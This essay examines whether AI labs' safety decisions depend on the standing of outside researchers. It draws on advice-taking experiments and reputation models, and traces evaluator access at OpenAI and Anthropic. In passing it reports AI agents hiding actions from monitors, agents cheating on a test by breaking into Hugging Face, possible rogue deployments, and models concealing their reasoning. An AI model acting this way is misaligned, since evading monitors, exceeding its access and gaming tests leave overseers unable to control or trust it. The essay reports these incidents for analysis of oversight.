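# Whether AI developers' decisions respond to the reputation of safety researchers and critics

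## The question and the people in it

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, commonly called labs, regularly receive advice and criticism on safety from people they do not employ. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known labs, and their responses vary widely. In 2025 OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from reviewers it had invited to check its risk testing of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. No lab paused when more than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling for a halt of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Labs may listen to specialists whose competence they respect, or the specialists may have asked for much less. The question is how much a lab's response depends on who is speaking, after accounting for what that person is asking for.

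A researcher's standing, or reputation, is how highly safety researchers, machine-learning researchers and the labs' own technical staff rate that researcher's competence and honesty. Standing is separate from fame, so on how to test a model, a biosecurity specialist unknown to the public may have much higher standing than a famous entrepreneur. An outside researcher is someone who studies or assesses a lab's safety without working for the lab, whether or not the lab invited the work. Adoption means a change in the lab's practice that matches a recommendation.

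The audience and the labs overlap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that academic experts constantly move into corporate labs and back, and that corporate papers dominate the citations in research on AI safety and reliability. Labs therefore help to build the reputations that may later influence their decisions.

Much of the evidence on adoption comes from documents the labs publish themselves. A safety framework is a lab's policy on which model capabilities trigger which precautions. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Labs publish a system card with a model to report its tests and risks. OpenAI called the one for gpt-oss a "model card" because other developers would build the models into many different systems. Some advice concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes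 out before answering. Chain-of-thought monitorability is the degree to which that reasoning lets people see what the model is doing and why.

### Four kinds of outsider

Contracted evaluators examine a model or a lab's methods under an agreement with the lab. They include METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by models, and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models before release, by arrangement with the labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together have a few hundred full-time staff. In a field this small, a lab's researchers are likely to know an evaluator's earlier work at first hand.

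Academics, by contrast, get their standing from peer-reviewed publication, and most of them work with the same public products as any customer. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find their flaws. Developers may also fail to act on a flaw reported in good faith. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) cites Boucher and colleagues, who told the makers of several commercial language models that the models could be attacked with invisible characters and received little response.

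Public critics (campaigning organisations, journalists, newsletter writers) need no permission from a lab and often address lawmakers or the public rather than the lab. Their standing among specialists ranges from very high to none. The remaining group is former employees, who know how their old lab makes decisions and often still have friends there. They may also owe it confidentiality, and the lab can portray them as aggrieved.

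People move between these groups or belong to several. Daniel Kang, an academic computer scientist, reviewed the gpt-oss tests at OpenAI's invitation, alongside METR and SecureBio. Miles Brundage, lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked at OpenAI before founding an institute that promotes independent audits of labs.

In *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on audits, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) use "external" only for overseers with no employment or contractual tie to the company. A first-party audit is a company's check of its own products, a second-party audit is done by a contractual counterparty or someone the counterparty hires, and a third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. A hired consultant may therefore count as a third party without being external. This stricter definition of "external" is useful because a contract gives the lab some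 control over what the outsider can say. METR (2025), for example, reviewed the gpt-oss tests under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review.

### Who decides inside a lab

Different people in a lab control different decisions, and an outsider may have standing with only some of them. Research leads decide how to run an experiment and can adopt a suggestion about method almost at once. A safety committee judges whether test results cross a threshold in the safety framework. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group. Both the group and the researchers who had run the tests on gpt-oss received the reviewers' recommendations, and the group concluded that the model, even if deliberately misused, fell short of the framework's "High" level of biological and cyber capability. Executives weigh competitors and revenue in larger decisions, such as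 whether and when to release a model. A board appoints the executives and can remove them.

Legal and communications staff are less visible. They typically handle the terms on which outsiders see confidential material and the wording of what the company publishes. In the gpt-oss case, OpenAI asked METR to delete a comparison between the published research paper and an earlier draft, saying that drafts were confidential. METR complied and said its conclusions had not changed. METR did not specify in its account which staff made the request.

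Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessors usually cannot see a lab's internal processes and governance, so public records more often show that a lab changed something than who changed it or whose advice they followed. The professional audience, as defined, includes technical staff but not lawyers, investors or most board members. A researcher's reputation therefore probably counts most in decisions that technical staff can make themselves, and less as a decision moves up to people who know the researcher only by hearsay.

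### Heard, admitted, endorsed, followed

Accounts of influence often conflate four outcomes that can occur separately. A lab has heard a critic when its leaders acknowledge the argument. Company leaders acknowledged the 2023 letter's argument in interviews and US Senate hearings but went on building larger models, as Aguirre (2024) complained a year later in *The Pause Letter*. A lab admits an outsider when it grants access to unreleased models, documents or staff. The gpt-oss reviewers received a draft paper, a one-hour session with its authors and details of the training data before OpenAI had accepted any recommendations.

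Endorsement is public support for a proposal. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an open letter on being able to pace frontier development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 employees of leading labs who had signed it. Such an endorsement does not by itself change any training run. Only the last outcome, in which a developer follows the advice, is adoption.

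Critics can also be influential without having access to a company. Raji and colleagues list outside investigations of automated decision systems that led to voluntary moratoriums, lawsuits, and the recall or redesign of the product, often without the company's cooperation. A company's public use of an outsider's work does not show that it took the outsider's advice. In symbolic adoption, a company announces a recommended practice without changing what it does. A company can also use a critic's reputation to promote its product. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while legal challenges over how it had collected people's faces continued.

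### Why adoption alone proves little

Suppose a survey found that labs adopt half of what eminent advisers recommend and a tenth of what obscure ones do. The gap would not measure the effect of reputation, because researchers tend to earn standing by being right, so the eminent advisers' recommendations may be better. A lab that read every proposal with the names removed might still choose more of theirs. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) call this the problem of unobserved quality in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, a study of status among internet engineers. They add that success can also produce status. This could easily happen with labs, since an invitation from OpenAI or Anthropic is itself a credential.

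The difference in how much each group asked for also confuses the comparison. OpenAI told the gpt-oss reviewers that it would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. The 2023 letter, signed by pre-eminent AI researchers, asked every lab to suspend its central activity for half a year. Both groups included people of high standing, so their requests are a more obvious explanation for the difference in response than their reputations.

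Labs also choose whom to invite, and may prefer people who already share their view of a problem. The people they choose have reason to stay welcome. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and warn that they may therefore soften critical conclusions. An adviser who has learned which requests a lab will refuse may stop making them. The lab then adopts a larger share of the adviser's requests even though the adviser has less influence.

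Those who advise AI developers and the developers they advise sometimes overlap. According to its model card, OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought of the gpt-oss models, meaning it did not train them to make their written reasoning look acceptable. This fits a position paper that had urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. But OpenAI had joined that paper, and its own earlier research had found that models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving. OpenAI might well have done the same without the paper.

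These problems mostly make reputation seem more influential than it is, but counting adopted recommendations can also miss some of its influence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company expecting independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. If a lab fixes a weakness because a respected evaluator is about to review its work, the count won't include that fix, because the evaluator never had to recommend it.

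METR had much the same standing for every item on its list, so its reputation is unlikely to explain why OpenAI took up some items and left others. OpenAI probably chose among them on their merits, cost or convenience. The review contains no evidence on whether OpenAI would have taken up fewer of the same items from an unknown reviewer.

### The ideal test

The cleanest way to find out would be for an experimenter to send the same recommendations to comparable decision-makers under a respected name, an unknown name or no name, assigned at random, and later record what the recipients had changed. Nobody appears to have published such a test on AI labs, or a natural experiment that comes near it. The test would be hard to run because there are few labs, and their staff know the leading evaluators and could check with them. Putting a false name on advice about a dangerous model would also be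 a serious deception.

Researchers have come closer in other settings. Simcoe and Waguespack studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Between 2000 and 2003, its overloaded staff often replaced some authors' names with "et al." in the emails announcing new proposals. Simcoe and Waguespack classed authors as high-status if they had chaired a working group, a post comparable to editing a journal. They compared how much a proposal's chance of publication fell when "et al." hid a high-status author's name and when it hid another author's name. High-status authors got more of their proposals published, and according to the published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the visibility of their names explains up to three-quarters of that advantage. This is striking because any reader could have found the missing names on the proposal's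 front page.

However, the effect disappeared for proposals that working groups had in effect commissioned, which received more scrutiny from the start. Proposals with visible high-status names also got more discussion on the mailing lists. The names seem to have helped mainly by securing attention. An invited safety review resembles a commissioned proposal because the lab has already agreed to read it. If the pattern carries over to labs, which remains a conjecture, standing would mostly affect whose warnings a lab reads and whom it invites, and would have much less effect on what the lab then does with each recommendation.

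Experiments on peer review vary the author's name more directly. Researchers at the University of Innsbruck asked 3,300 colleagues to review an economics paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his little-known former student Sabiou Inoua, showing some of them only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some neither. According to *Pandora's Box*, 38.5 per cent of those who saw Smith's name agreed to review, compared with 28.5 per cent for Inoua's and 30.7 per cent for no name, and reviewers rated the paper highest under Smith's name. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports a controlled experiment at a computer science conference where only some reviewers could see who had written a paper. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by an estimated 1.63 for famous authors and 2.10 for authors from top companies.

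Other results are less clear. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports a much weaker effect of where authors work. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* adds that there are few controlled experiments, that they often cover a single journal or conference, and that their conclusions can conflict. These findings are also hard to apply to labs, because a reviewer loses nothing by favouring a famous author, whereas a lab that follows an adviser may have to spend staff time or computing power, or delay a release.

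Without an experiment on labs, the evidence has to come from individual cases. A lab accepting a suggestion that is easy to carry out from an adviser it picked is weak evidence that reputation influenced the decision. The evidence would be much stronger if a lab had ignored a burdensome request from several little-known critics and then granted the same request to a respected one, with no new incident or law in between.

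## How decision-makers weigh advice from a trusted adviser

A reviewer's reputation affects a lab's decisions most directly by changing what the lab believes. A lab that has seen a reviewer be right before has good reason to take the next warning seriously, even if nobody there is impressed by famous names. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large this effect can be.

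Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious flaw. Two reviewers each flag 80 per cent of the flawed systems, but reviewer A wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones and reviewer B wrongly flags 40 per cent. A flags 80 flawed systems and 45 sound ones, so a warning from A raises the chance that a system is flawed from 10 to 64 per cent. B flags 80 flawed systems and 360 sound ones, so a warning from B raises that chance only to about 18 per cent.

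A and B catch equally many flaws, so the whole difference comes from B's false alarms. When the reviewers find nothing wrong, those false alarms matter much less, and the chance of a flaw falls to about 2 per cent after A's review and about 4 per cent after B's. A reputation for false alarms thus weakens a reviewer's warnings far more than their reassurances. Whether a 64 per cent chance of a flaw justifies delaying a release depends on the downsides of the delay.

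Labs rarely know a reviewer's error rates, because outsiders have examined few of the most capable models and it may take years to learn whether a warning about, say, deception was right. Labs then have to rely on what other specialists think of the reviewer. Suppose a lab thinks a newcomer is equally likely to be as careful as A or as careless as B. A warning from the newcomer raises the chance of a flaw to 28 per cent. It also lowers the chance that the newcomer is careful from 50 to 22 per cent, because careless reviewers issue many more warnings. If the flaw proves real, that chance returns only to 50 per cent, since both kinds of reviewer catch real flaws equally often. If the newcomer had found nothing wrong, it would have risen to 61 per cent. In this example, a newcomer cannot improve their reputation by giving a warning, even a correct one. That would change if careful reviewers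 also caught more of the real flaws.

### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists measure how far people actually follow an adviser with a quantity called the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance between one's own estimate and the adviser's that one moves after hearing the adviser:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a lab's security team estimates that a skilled attacker would need 100 hours to break a safeguard. An outside researcher estimates 160 hours, and the team revises its estimate to 118. The team has moved 18 of the 60 hours between the two original estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the team ignored the researcher, and a weight of 1 means that it adopted the researcher's estimate. The measure requires numerical estimates, and someone has to record the team's first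 estimate before the advice arrives. It also doesn't show how far the team should have moved, which depends on whose estimates are usually better.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies, and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions, which Yaniv and Kleinberger call egocentric discounting. Some discounting is sensible if the adviser knows less than the listener, but *Context of advice*, a later discussion of this research, notes that the best strategy can be calculated for these studies and that people gave advice less weight than they should have.

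The same studies tracked advisers' reputations. People formed an opinion of an adviser quickly and then revised it unevenly. Yaniv and Kleinberger wrote that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. For a safety researcher, this would mean that one conspicuous false alarm could hurt their reputation more than one correct warning had helped it.

One explanation for why people discount advice, according to Yaniv et al. (2012), is that they have access to their own thoughts but not to other people's. Lab staff are in this position when an outsider sends a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. They may also have more reason than most people to discount advice, because they have often worked for months with a model that the outsider has seen only briefly. Yaniv et al. add that people who receive several opinions give them about the same total weight whether there are two, four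 or eight. If lab staff do the same, hiring more reviewers would add little to the group's influence.

People sometimes ask for advice for reasons other than accuracy. *Trust is a two-way street* lists motives such as sharing responsibility for a decision or confirming a view they already hold. A lab with such motives might want the most respected reviewer it could find and still give the advice almost no weight. An invitation to an eminent outsider is therefore poor evidence that the lab is open to changing its beliefs.

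These experiments also leave out most of how a company makes decisions. Participants revise a private estimate and don't have to persuade anyone else. At a lab, an engineer who hears the advice may shift a third of the way towards it but fail to change a manager's mind at all.

### The same article under two names

Weight of advice measures how far people move toward advice, but it does not separate the effect of the adviser's name from that of the advice's quality. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, separated the two by holding the text constant. They gave Yale students articles on four controversial subjects, attributing each article to a trusted source for some students and a distrusted one for others. For example, an article on whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built was attributed to either the physicist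 Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In a survey five days earlier, about 94 per cent of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, against about 1 per cent for *Pravda*. To keep the students from connecting the survey with the articles, one of the experimenters presented the articles as material for a guest lecture in their history class.

Immediately after reading, students had moved towards an article's position in a net 23.0 per cent of cases when it carried a trusted name, and in 6.6 per cent when it carried a distrusted one. Hovland and Weiss calculated these net figures by subtracting the cases in which students moved away from the article's position. The figures cover the 61 students who attended all three sessions, each of whom read four articles. The effect varied a great deal by subject. For the article on submarines, the figures were 36.0 per cent and zero,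 but an article on the future of cinemas was slightly more persuasive under a gossip columnist's name than under that of *Fortune* magazine.

Students at Yale learned almost as much from sources they distrusted as from those they trusted. They answered 84.0 per cent of factual questions correctly after reading articles attributed to trusted sources and 81.5 per cent after reading those attributed to distrusted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Simcoe and Waguespack's study of internet engineers, well-known names seemed to help mainly by getting proposals read. But the Yale students all read the articles, and the named source still affected what they believed. A lab's staff might therefore read a review in full and still find it less convincing if they distrust the reviewer.

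Hovland and Weiss compared trusted sources with distrusted ones but included no neutral source. They attributed the gap mainly to students rejecting the distrusted names, but said that further research with a neutral baseline was needed to settle the matter. Many outside researchers are unknown to the labs, and the experiment cannot show how much they would gain by becoming respected.

The gap also disappeared within four weeks. Agreement with the trusted sources fell by 10.7 percentage points, to about 12 per cent, and agreement with the distrusted ones rose by 7.4, to about 14 per cent. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students still remembered the argument but no longer connected it with the source they had rejected. The ideas of a critic whom a lab dismisses might gain support there in the same way, once people forget the source. However, Hovland and Weiss did not expect this to happen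 when a communicator and a position are so closely associated that one brings the other to mind, as they are for the best-known critics of AI companies.

Hovland and Weiss warned that their subjects were all college students and a captive audience. The students also gave up nothing by changing their minds about submarines. Lab staff know far more about their models than the students knew about naval engineering, and they can often test an outsider's claims. When they can, the outsider's reputation probably matters less to them. On questions that no one can yet test, such as how a much more capable future model would behave, lab staff are in a situation closer to the students'.

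### Credibility that an adviser can spend

Advisers know that people are judging them and may change their advice accordingly. Economists have modeled this with a listener who hears from the same adviser repeatedly and is unsure of the adviser's motives.

In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), the listener can learn whether an adviser is reliable only from what the adviser does. An adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, which gives both of them a reason to continue their arrangement without a binding contract. But an adviser whose aims secretly differ from the listener's can also benefit from being credible, by giving accurate advice for a while and then using the accumulated trust to mislead when that is advantageous. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) apply the idea to secret intelligence sources and write that in models of this kind "early trust-building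 typically precedes exploitation".

Sobel's model gives an honest researcher who fears being called an alarmist no reason to tone down accurate advice. In the model, an adviser who is secretly an opponent wants the listener to be wrong, so accurate advice sets the honest researcher apart. The model implies that the researcher should keep reporting what the evidence supports and wait for a track record to build.

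The model is less favourable to a researcher whom others suspect of being a company ally. An evaluator who secretly favoured a lab could accurately report a string of small flaws, win the trust of regulators and other researchers, and then approve an AI model that should have failed. Until then, the evaluator's record would look the same as an honest evaluator's. Past accuracy is therefore less reassuring when the stakes suddenly rise, because whoever benefits from a misleading verdict then has more to gain.

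### Why an honest adviser may hold back

Sobel assumed that the honest adviser tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, dropped that assumption and found that an honest adviser may have a reason to lie. His main example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. If she said so, a policymaker would think she was more likely to be racist and would discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgement, only so that the policymaker will listen to her later advice.

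Morris's model has two rounds. In each, the world is in one of two states with equal probability, and the adviser sees a clue that is usually right. The listener hears the adviser's report, acts on it, and then learns the true state. An honest adviser wants the same outcome as the listener, while a biased one always pushes the decision in the same known direction. Unlike the adviser in Sobel's model who wants the listener to be wrong, Morris's biased adviser will tell the truth when doing so serves its aim.

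Applied to a lab, the two states could be that a model is dangerous or that it is acceptable, and the biased adviser would be an alarmist who warns whatever the evidence. Let the clue be right three times in four, and let the lab think it equally likely that the researcher is honest or an alarmist. Morris's formulas then give the following results if the honest researcher always reports her clue truthfully and the alarmist always warns:

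| What the researcher reports | What the lab later learns | Lab's belief that she is honest (before: 50%) | How likely the lab would think danger after her next warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | The model was dangerous | 43% | 57% |
| Danger | The model was acceptable | 20% | 53% |
| No danger | Either | 100% | 75% |

In the first row, the researcher warned and was right, yet the lab trusts her less than before. An alarmist would have given that warning every time, whereas an honest researcher would have missed the danger a quarter of the time, so the warning makes it slightly more likely that she is an alarmist. A reassuring report shows that she is not, because an alarmist would never make one. If she reassures the lab now, it will give her next warning far more weight.

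An honest researcher who cares only about the lab's decisions has to choose between being useful now and being believed later. Morris shows that she tells the truth if the present decision matters enough compared with future ones. If the future matters much more, her reports convey nothing, because the lab knows she has a reason to reassure it whatever she has seen. The model suggests that researchers will suppress minor concerns and speak up about grave ones. But a hidden opponent of the kind Sobel describes may also behave well over small matters and make a dramatic claim when the stakes are high. A lab that hears a sudden grave warning from a normally restrained researcher can't tell from this pattern alone whether she is honest or a hidden opponent.

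A researcher who fears looking like a company ally faces the opposite temptation. Regulators and fellow safety researchers are suspicious of an evaluator who approves every model, so an honest evaluator who finds a model acceptable has a reason to sound more critical than the evidence warrants. The direction of the bias depends on the audience, and a published report reaches both audiences at once. Morris considers an adviser whom the listener might suspect of either bias. If the adviser can only say yes or no, honest reporting is still possible. If there are many possible answers, he expects advisers to choose ones near the middle, which in a safety review would mean many findings of "moderate concern".

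An earlier draft, Morris (1997), also focuses on the biased adviser but considers other kinds, including one who is truthful but incompetent. A good scientist who observes something very surprising may keep quiet, because incompetent scientists report surprising things more often, so people might not take her later findings seriously. She does better to build her reputation with conservative results first. The newcomer in the example of reviewers A and B has the same problem, since a correct warning could not raise a reviewer's standing. The possibility of incompetence may explain the fear of seeming alarmist better than the possibility of bias, because people who call a researcher alarmist often mean that she has poor judgement rather than a hidden agenda.

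Experts may also give vaguer advice to protect their reputations. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) models an expert who recommends an action and can add the condition under which it would be good. A competent expert's condition makes the advice more accurate, but it also lets the listener find out whether the expert is competent. Experts leave the condition out when the harm from a fall in reputation is large enough relative to the benefit from a rise. A safety researcher in this position might tell a lab to delay a release without saying which test result would make the release acceptable, although that is probably what the lab most needs to know.

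Several things can weaken Morris's result. It applies to judgements that the listener cannot verify. If the adviser can later prove what she saw, concern for her reputation will keep her honest, so a researcher with a repeatable method for defeating a safeguard has much less reason to hold back than one with a hunch that a model is concealing its aims. An adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is also more likely to speak plainly. Finally, a listener would generally want to commit in advance to how he will respond to each report, if he could. A safety framework is a partial commitment of this kind, because the lab writes it before testing the model but must still judge whether the model has crossed a threshold.

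Morris finds that judging advisers can still help listeners, because biased advisers may behave better when they have a reputation to protect, and listeners learn whom to trust. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest advice depends on the circumstances. In *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2015) identify circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take an unpopular position for the sake of their reputation. Some outspoken critics of AI companies may therefore be protecting their standing as much as cautious ones are. The theory shows that fear for one's reputation can distort honest advice, but finding out how often this happens among safety researchers would require comparing what they tell labs with what they privately believe.

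### Software vendors and a recognised intermediary

Software security provides evidence from firms that had to change a real product. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied how quickly vendors released patches, the updates that repair security flaws. It used data from SecurityFocus, a website that published reports of flaws, and from the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT), a recognised body that receives such reports and deals with vendors about them. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed. The main results also held in a second public data set.

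This is consistent with firms acting sooner because they respected the messenger. But Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) offered two other explanations in an earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*: CERT might have stronger lines of communication with vendors, and its analysis of the flaws might be valuable in itself. CERT may also have handled different kinds of flaws from those that reached the public by other routes, and vendors reacted faster to severe ones. Isolating the effect of CERT's name would have required sending vendors equally good reports through equally good channels under the name of an unknown body.

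Publicity had a clearer effect. Once a flaw became public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. The 2006 version estimated that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. This pressure does not depend much on the finder's reputation, because attackers can use a published flaw no matter who found it. Researchers with little standing may therefore be able to get a company to act by publishing, if others can confirm their findings.

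Some reports of flaws in AI models resemble reports of flaws in ordinary software. If a researcher finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, the lab can reproduce the problem and may be able to block it. A researcher who argues that a model could behave well during tests and badly afterwards has no comparable demonstration and no agreed fix to propose, so the lab has to rely more on its opinion of the researcher's judgement. A lab that follows advice not to release a model also gives up the sales, whereas a software vendor can patch a flaw and keep selling its product.

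## Which outsiders the labs let in, and on what terms

Reputation can also affect what a lab does by helping a researcher get access. Labs invite people whose competence they respect, and what those people see lets them give specific advice, which engineers can act on without first settling a general argument about risk. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model behaves well in tests and badly afterwards can usually only argue the point from outside. Inside the lab, the same researcher could search the records of the model's training and of its work for the company's own staff, and might find an instance of the behavior.

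In the summer of 2026, the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research took part in a pilot at OpenAI. Each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, as CNA reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Without access to the code, an outsider could have told OpenAI only that its monitoring might have gaps. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

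During the visit, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed.

Labs choose whom to admit, so they can also keep critics out. More than 100 AI researchers complained of this in a 2024 open letter to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which Exame covered in *Pesquisadores afirmam que gigantes da IA impedem avaliações independentes de seus algoritmos*. They argued that special access programmes encourage favouritism, since the companies pick their own evaluators. They asked instead for legal and technical protection for people who test the companies' products, because some researchers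 feared account bans or lawsuits. Such protection would not depend on a lab's opinion of the researcher, but it would not give researchers access to internal records.

### METR's way into the labs

METR has had more of this access than most groups, and its terms have changed considerably. Its staff first worked with the labs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, while they were still part of the Alignment Research Center. They could not train GPT-4 further to bring out hidden abilities, and they never had the version that OpenAI released. They worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and neither lab had formally committed to considering their findings when deciding on a release. When some people began to describe METR as an auditor, METR corrected them, saying that it had run informal pilots or research collaborations and had not provided meaningful oversight.

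METR later began reviewing the labs' own arguments about risk. Its *Featured Research* page lists an October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning deliberate harmful action by a model against the people relying on it. For the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version, which let METR compare the full report with the public one. METR (2026) committed to publishing an updated review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions.

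For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR then assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make these deployments highly robust against efforts to stop them.

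The four companies had no right to approve the published report. This was a change from the year before, when METR had needed OpenAI's permission to publish its account of the gpt-oss review. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and each could have its own non-public information removed or anonymized. Until a company had approved the release of such information, it could also leave the project without public notice. A company that expected an unflattering result could therefore have withdrawn without readers knowing it had taken part. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

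An incident in July 2026 led to METR's next large investigation. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, examine what the agents had done. The three initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

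The agents had produced far more text than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. Their report warned that these other agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", and Greenblatt later wrote that their analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators also could not question the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI said it had cut off access to that model, even for its own researchers. Critics objected that the investigation covered only about a week of activity. OpenAI extended the visit when the investigators needed more data, but it still decided how long they stayed and what they could examine.

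### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He also pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to its internal systems, documents or staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day and promised the evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

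The evaluators' reputations probably don't explain the timing of these pledges. Miles Brundage's new institute was already advocating audits of the leading labs in January (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026), and METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for months. Yet in August evaluators were still in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Between the summer and the pledges, the public learned about the Hugging Face attack and political pressure on the labs grew. These events probably persuaded the labs to let outsiders in. The evaluators' reputations are more likely to explain which outsiders the labs chose.

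The pledges left most of the terms open. OpenAI soon published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Reuters found in October that both labs had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Some of that fear is reasonable, because details of how a lab trains a model may be valuable to competitors. Those details may also be necessary for judging whether the model is safe.

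METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Someone familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety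 push*.

METR was the only group in the highest tier in October. Six of its researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The researchers could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto METR's findings.

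In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Such a system depends heavily on the evaluators' reputations, since readers cannot check the withheld evidence and must decide whether to trust the evaluators who saw it.

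### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the work as an evaluation of model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Each group has a different task.

Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers by testing four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Transluce will study the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer), will help to monitor and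 debug training runs.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. But it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". The two had also tentatively agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope.

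The table compares these terms with Anthropic's. The OpenAI details come from announcements by OpenAI and Apollo, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, and from *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio.

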